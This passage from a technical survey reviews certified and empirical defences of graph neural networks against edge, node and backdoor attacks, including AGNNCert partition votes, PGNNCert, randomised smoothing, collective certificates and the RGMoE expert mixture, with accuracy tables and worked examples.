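| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Amazon products | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Papers from 2023 onwards | 57.7% | 51.0% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

Much of the language-model version's advantage under attack already existed on clean graphs. On the products data, it led by 19.9 points before the attack and 20.5 after. It still loses 0.6 to 3.9 fewer points to the attack on every dataset. On PubMed, however, the GCN was slightly less accurate under Metattack with LLaMA-2 features than with the older ones.

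Language models may have seen Cora and PubMed, including their labels, during training. Ma and colleagues therefore included recent papers, and the advantage persisted on those papers. They also fine-tuned E5-Large on increasing amounts of test data. This raised accuracy but left the relative loss under attack about the same, so leaked labels probably do not explain the smaller losses.

GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, was the most robust of the three GNNs to edge attacks. On Cora with the older features, its accuracy was 65.5% after five Nettack changes per target, compared with 58.2% for the GCN.

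None of the attackers adapted to the models. They knew the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but not the encoder or the GNN, so the edge results measure transfer from substitute models. If those substitutes resembled the word-based versions more closely, that could explain part of the gap.

Text encoders also give the attacker a new target. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack on PubMed with sentence-level rewriting of the text, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.4% with the older features and from 84.7% to 77.1% with E5-Large. This cut E5-Large's lead from 10.6 points to 3.7.

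## Votes among graph networks and subgraphs

Soft-Median, RUNG and the other defences in the previous section run one network on the whole graph, so a single false edge can affect the result for every node near it. A vote can limit that effect. The defender can prove how many changes the vote withstands if each voter receives a different part of the graph, but when several networks all receive the whole graph, the only evidence of robustness so far comes from testing them against attacks.

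### The partition vote

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, classify a node or a whole graph in four steps.

1. Write each edge as a string made of its two nodes' numbers, smaller number first. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string into a random-looking integer, assigns the edge to one of $T$ subgraphs.
2. Build the $T$ subgraphs. Each keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own edges.
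3. Run the same classifier on every subgraph and count each answer as a vote.
4. Return the commonest label. If two labels tie, the one listed first wins.

The hash assigns a pair of nodes to the same subgraph whether or not an edge joins them. Adding or deleting an edge therefore changes one subgraph and leaves the other $T-1$ identical, and on identical subgraphs the classifier gives identical answers. It follows that $m$ edge changes alter at most $m$ votes. At worst, each altered vote moves from the winning label $a$ to the runner-up $b$, which cuts the winner's lead by two. If the labels have $c_a$ and $c_b$ votes, the result cannot change as long as

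$$m\le M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if $b$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 35 votes against 12, $M$ is 11. Eleven changes can at worst make the score 24 to 23, while a twelfth could reverse the result.

The proof requires only a cap on how many votes each change can affect. Unlike the simple argument for ensembles, it does not assume that the voters fail independently, and here they all use the same network. Shared mistakes can still shrink the lead or give the wrong label the most votes, but the vote count already includes their effect. The certificate holds with certainty because it involves no sampling.

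The hash must always give the same output for the same input, and it must not depend on the graph's structure. If the defender instead split the graph into clusters, one false edge could merge two clusters and change many subgraphs at once. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) states the same two conditions for a related defence, XGNNCert.

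A drawback is that the result depends on how the nodes are numbered. An ordinary GNN gives the same answer if someone renumbers the atoms of a molecule, but a partition vote may not. Li and Wang mention that rewriting a program without changing what it does may alter many node numbers in its graph, which makes AGNNCert hard to use for comparing programs.

### Changed nodes and features

An attacker may also inject nodes, delete them or change their features. Under the edge-centred division just described, a changed node can affect other nodes only in subgraphs where it has an edge. A node with 20 edges can therefore alter up to 20 votes, and an injected node with enough edges can alter more votes than any certificate tolerates.

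Li and Wang's node-centred division removes this weakness. It replaces each edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ with two one-way edges, $u\to v$ and $v\to u$, and assigns each to a subgraph by hashing only the index of its starting node. All the edges that leave $u$ then lie in one subgraph. In the other subgraphs, $u$ can receive information but not pass it on, so an injected account with a thousand friends alters at most one vote about any other account.

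Changing the edge between $u$ and $v$ can affect two different subgraphs, in which case only $v$ receives different information in one and only $u$ in the other. The change alters at most one vote per node. The table gives the most votes about one target node that each change can alter.

| Change | Edge-centred | Node-centred |
|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | 1 |
| An injected or deleted node with 20 edges | 20 | 1 |
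| New features for another node with 20 edges | 20 | 1 |
| New features for the target itself | $T$ | $T$ |

The last row is an exception to Li and Wang's claim to cover arbitrary changes. Their proof shows that a node without outgoing edges cannot affect other nodes, but the target's own features appear in every subgraph. Their motivating example is a fake account that edits its profile, its connections and its network of other fake accounts to avoid detection. The certificate covers changes to the connections and the other accounts, but not to the profile of the account being examined.

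Classifying a whole graph requires another adjustment because the readout pools all nodes, including isolated ones. In the node-centred version, each subgraph keeps only the nodes assigned to it and adds one node with zero features, which receives an edge from each of the others.

### How much of the graph each vote uses

Li and Wang trained their classifiers on both whole graphs and subgraphs. The table gives clean accuracy with a GCN. The first four datasets are for node classification, and the others are for classifying whole graphs.

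| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | AGNNCert, edge-centred | AGNNCert, node-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| CiteSeer | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 86% | 81% | 82% |
| Amazon-C | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| AIDS | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| MUTAG | 71% | 66% | 65% |
| PROTEINS | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| DD | 80% | 79% | 81% |

The vote lowers clean accuracy by at most six points, and the certificates are large. Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification with 200 changes, and about 60% for graph classification with 10. On Cora-ML, 200 changes amount to 2.4% of the 8,416 edges. The smoothing certificates that Gosch and colleagues computed for single GNNs covered at most three added edges.

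However, these certificates are large mainly because the vote makes little use of the graph. $M$ can never exceed $T/2$, so certifying 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs. A node in Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours on average. If a node has six, its edges lie in at most six of the 400 subgraphs. In the other 394 the node is isolated, so the classifier gives it the same label each time, based on its own features. Those 394 votes decide the result whatever the neighbours are. With 400 subgraphs, neighbours can affect a node's label only if it has at least 200 of them, and even in Amazon-C the average is 71.5.

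An MLP, which ignores edges, is therefore a harder test for AGNNCert than the two certified defences Li and Wang chose as baselines. Hou and colleagues' MLP scored 65.0% on the Cora-ML test set, though with a different data split, so AGNNCert's 68–70% might be a small improvement or none. Training on the whole graph could help AGNNCert's classifier even if the votes barely depend on the edges.

Fewer subgraphs would give the neighbours more influence but reduce the certificate. With ten subgraphs, a node with six neighbours could have edges in more than half of them, but $M$ could not exceed 5. The same trade-off applies to graph classification. AIDS molecules have about 16 edges on average, so with 30 subgraphs, about half or more of the subgraphs have no edges. DD graphs have about 716 edges on average, or about 24 per subgraph.

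XGNNCert, which also certifies explanations of a network's predictions, makes the subgraphs denser. It takes the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is linked, and adds to each subgraph edges that the hash assigns to other subgraphs. These extra edges do not depend on which edges the real graph has, so the attacker cannot alter them, and changing one edge of the real graph still affects only one subgraph. However, they also add no information about the real graph.

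Voting also takes more computation. On Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products, testing took 107 seconds with AGNNCert and 1.1 seconds with an undefended network. Clean accuracy fell from 72% to 68%.

### Votes against poisoning

AGNNCert assumes clean training data. Under a poisoning attack, one false edge could affect the shared classifier and therefore every vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the vote to this case. Its defence, PGNNCert, trains a separate classifier for each subgraph number, using only the subgraphs with that number. A changed edge then affects one training set and one classifier, and the same vote count gives the certificate. The argument also requires that training on an unchanged set always produces the same classifier, which a fixed random seed can ensure.

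With node-centred division, an edge change counts twice for node classification, because it alters one-way edges in two training sets and can affect the training of both classifiers. For graph classification it still counts once. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not inject or delete labelled training nodes. The proof needs a similar assumption about changed features, because every classifier trains on the labelled nodes' own features.

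The table gives certified accuracy for graph classification after changes to edges in the training data. Bagging, the baseline, trains each voter on a random sample of the training graphs.

| Dataset and method | No change | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, edge-centred | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS, node-centred | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
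| DD, bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, edge-centred | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, node-centred | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly improves on bagging, but the budgets are small. Each budget covers all the training graphs together, and the training half of PROTEINS contains about 40,000 edges, so ten changes are only about 0.025% of that number.

Real attacks may do much less damage than the certificates allow for. With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, the node-centred version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% for 25 changes. When Metattack made 40 changes, measured accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. But Metattack was not designed to attack the vote, so an adaptive attack could reduce accuracy further.

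### Smoothing a discrete graph

Randomised smoothing is the main alternative to a partition. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the Gaussian noise with discrete noise. Each value stays the same with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise changes to one of the other possible values at random. In a graph, each pair of nodes switches between linked and unlinked with probability $1-\alpha$.

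Suppose $\alpha=0.8$, the classifier gives the correct label on a share $p=0.9$ of noisy graphs, and the attacker changes one pair. Before the attack, 80% of noisy graphs have the pair's original value. Afterwards only 20% do. The classifier that loses most from this change is correct on all the graphs with the original value and on half of the others. Its share of correct answers falls to $0.2+\tfrac12\times0.8=0.6$, so the correct label keeps its majority. In general, for $p\ge\alpha$, the share after one change is at least

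$$(1-\alpha)+(p-\alpha)\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Lee and colleagues prove that, for two classes, their certificates are the largest possible given $p$ alone. At $\alpha=0.8$, $p$ must exceed 0.875 to certify one change, 0.969 to certify two, and 0.992 to certify three.

This kind of noise works badly on sparse graphs. On Cora, flipping 20% of all pairs of nodes would add more than 700,000 false edges to about 5,000 real ones. Bi-RS, a smoothing defence against injected nodes, avoids this by only deleting edges and nodes. Li and Wang tested it with deletion probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 for both edges and nodes, so its voters also receive only a small part of the graph.

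Each certificate from Bi-RS has up to a 1% chance of being wrong and requires 50,000 noisy graphs. Bi-RS took nearly 17 hours to certify PubMed, compared with 45 seconds for AGNNCert. Bi-RS also limits the number of edges on each injected node, which Li and Wang set at five. Under that limit, edge-centred AGNNCert had about the same certified accuracy as Bi-RS. Node-centred AGNNCert had much higher certified accuracy and works without a limit on edges.

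### One attack on many nodes

The certificates for node classification so far each cover one node. If 70% of nodes are certified to keep their correct labels under 200 changes, any single attack of that size leaves at least 70% correct. This bound is often pessimistic because it allows a different set of changes for each remaining node, while a global attack has to damage all of them with the same set.

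A collective certificate uses this restriction. Suppose an attacker can delete ten edges from a graph with 100 correctly classified nodes whose labels depend on separate neighbourhoods. Each label can withstand one deletion but may change after two. No node is individually certified against ten deletions, so counting certified nodes doesn't guarantee that any label stays correct. But changing a label takes at least two deletions in that node's neighbourhood, so ten deletions can change at most five labels, and at least 95 stay correct.

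Neighbourhoods usually overlap, so the general case is an optimisation problem. Let $z_v$ be 1 if the attacker changes the label of node $v$, and $b_e$ be 1 if the attacker deletes edge $e$. Let $N(v)$ be the edges that can affect $v$, $M_v$ the number of deletions certified for it, and $B$ the budget. The largest number of changed labels is at most

$$\max_{b,z}\sum_v z_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e b_e\le B,\qquad \sum_{e\in N(v)}b_e\ge(M_v+1)\,z_v.$$

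Allowing fractions between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve and can only raise the maximum, so the result is still a valid limit. Added edges are harder to handle because they can join neighbourhoods that were separate. A collective certificate adds little on graphs where many nodes rely on the same few edges, because one set of deletions can damage them all.

### Ensembles of whole graph networks

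Other ensembles give every member the whole graph and are designed so that the members differ. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, compared 20 ways of doing this on 14 datasets. They measured difference by how often one member of a pair was right and the other wrong. Changing only the random seed produced the least difference, and training members on different groups of nodes produced the most. Among networks of different depths, the one with no message passing (an MLP) differed most from the others.

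With at most three members, the best ensembles were 0.7–3.9% more accurate than the best single network. These results concern clean accuracy, not robustness to attack.

RGMoE, which Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, introduced in October 2025, is a mixture of experts designed for robustness. It has up to 48 small GCNs, called experts, and a router that picks one-sixth of them for each node and weights their answers. The design started from an experiment with an ordinary mixture of graph networks on OGB-arXiv. About 20% of the experts resisted a backdoor attack, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to experts that did. (In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training graph and later attaches it to a node to get a chosen label.)

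RGMoE's diversity loss pushes the experts to rely on different neighbours. For each expert $k$ and node $v$, it estimates how much information the expert's output for $v$ carries about each neighbour, and collects the estimates in a vector $I_v^k$. For each pair of experts $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(I_v^i,I_v^j)-\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the similarity allowed without penalty. Suppose a node has three neighbours and $\mu=0.5$. If one expert's vector is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and another's is (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), their cosine is 0.23 and the penalty is zero. If both have the same vector, the penalty is 0.5. For a node with a single neighbour, the cosine of any two positive values is 1, so the loss cannot make the experts differ there.

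After training the experts, Feng and colleagues retrain the router:

1. For each node, measure how far the experts' predictions lie from their average.
2. Flag nodes whose disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean.
3. For flagged nodes, train the router towards the experts' average prediction, optionally with less weight on the class predicted originally. For the other labelled nodes, use the given labels.

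The aim is to give more influence to the minority of experts that an attack has not fooled. This depends on the experts disagreeing, so an attack that fools nearly all of them in the same way might not be flagged.

Three backdoor attacks on four datasets succeeded about 90–100% of the time against an ordinary GCN and at most 3.2% of the time against RGMoE. The table gives accuracy when the graph was attacked before training, either by PR-BCD, which changed 10% of edges, or by an injection attack called TDGIA.

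| Dataset and attack | GCN | Soft-Median | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, edges | 56.0% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Flickr, edges | 38.0% | 42.7% | 50.2% |
| OGB-arXiv, edges | 34.5% | 37.6% | 39.9% |
| Cora, injected nodes | 69.8% | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| Flickr, injected nodes | 43.2% | 42.7% | 49.6% |
| OGB-arXiv, injected nodes | 58.8% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

RGMoE did best in five of the six rows, but Soft-Median beat it under edge changes on Cora. On Flickr, RGMoE's accuracy under attack was higher than the 44.2% the GCN reached on a clean graph, so some of its lead there may come from better classification in general rather than robustness. On OGB-arXiv, every defence still lost a large part of its accuracy under the edge attack.

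The value of each component varied by attack. On PubMed, one backdoor attack succeeded 2% of the time without the diversity loss and 72% without the retrained router. On OGB-arXiv, another succeeded 91% of the time without the diversity loss and 2% without the retrained router.

Feng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on RGMoE. Such an attack could raise all the experts' losses together, keep their disagreement below the flagging threshold, and use a smooth substitute for the router's abrupt choice of experts. RGMoE's true robustness may therefore be well below these figures.

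The partition proof cannot fill this gap, because every expert and the router receive all of a node's neighbours, so one false edge could change all their outputs. A partition vote could in principle cover the budget of the Cora edge attack, but it would make poor use of the graph. The budget is ten per cent of the 5,429 edges in Feng and colleagues' version of Cora, or about 543 changes. Certifying that many requires at least 1,086 subgraphs, averaging five edges each.
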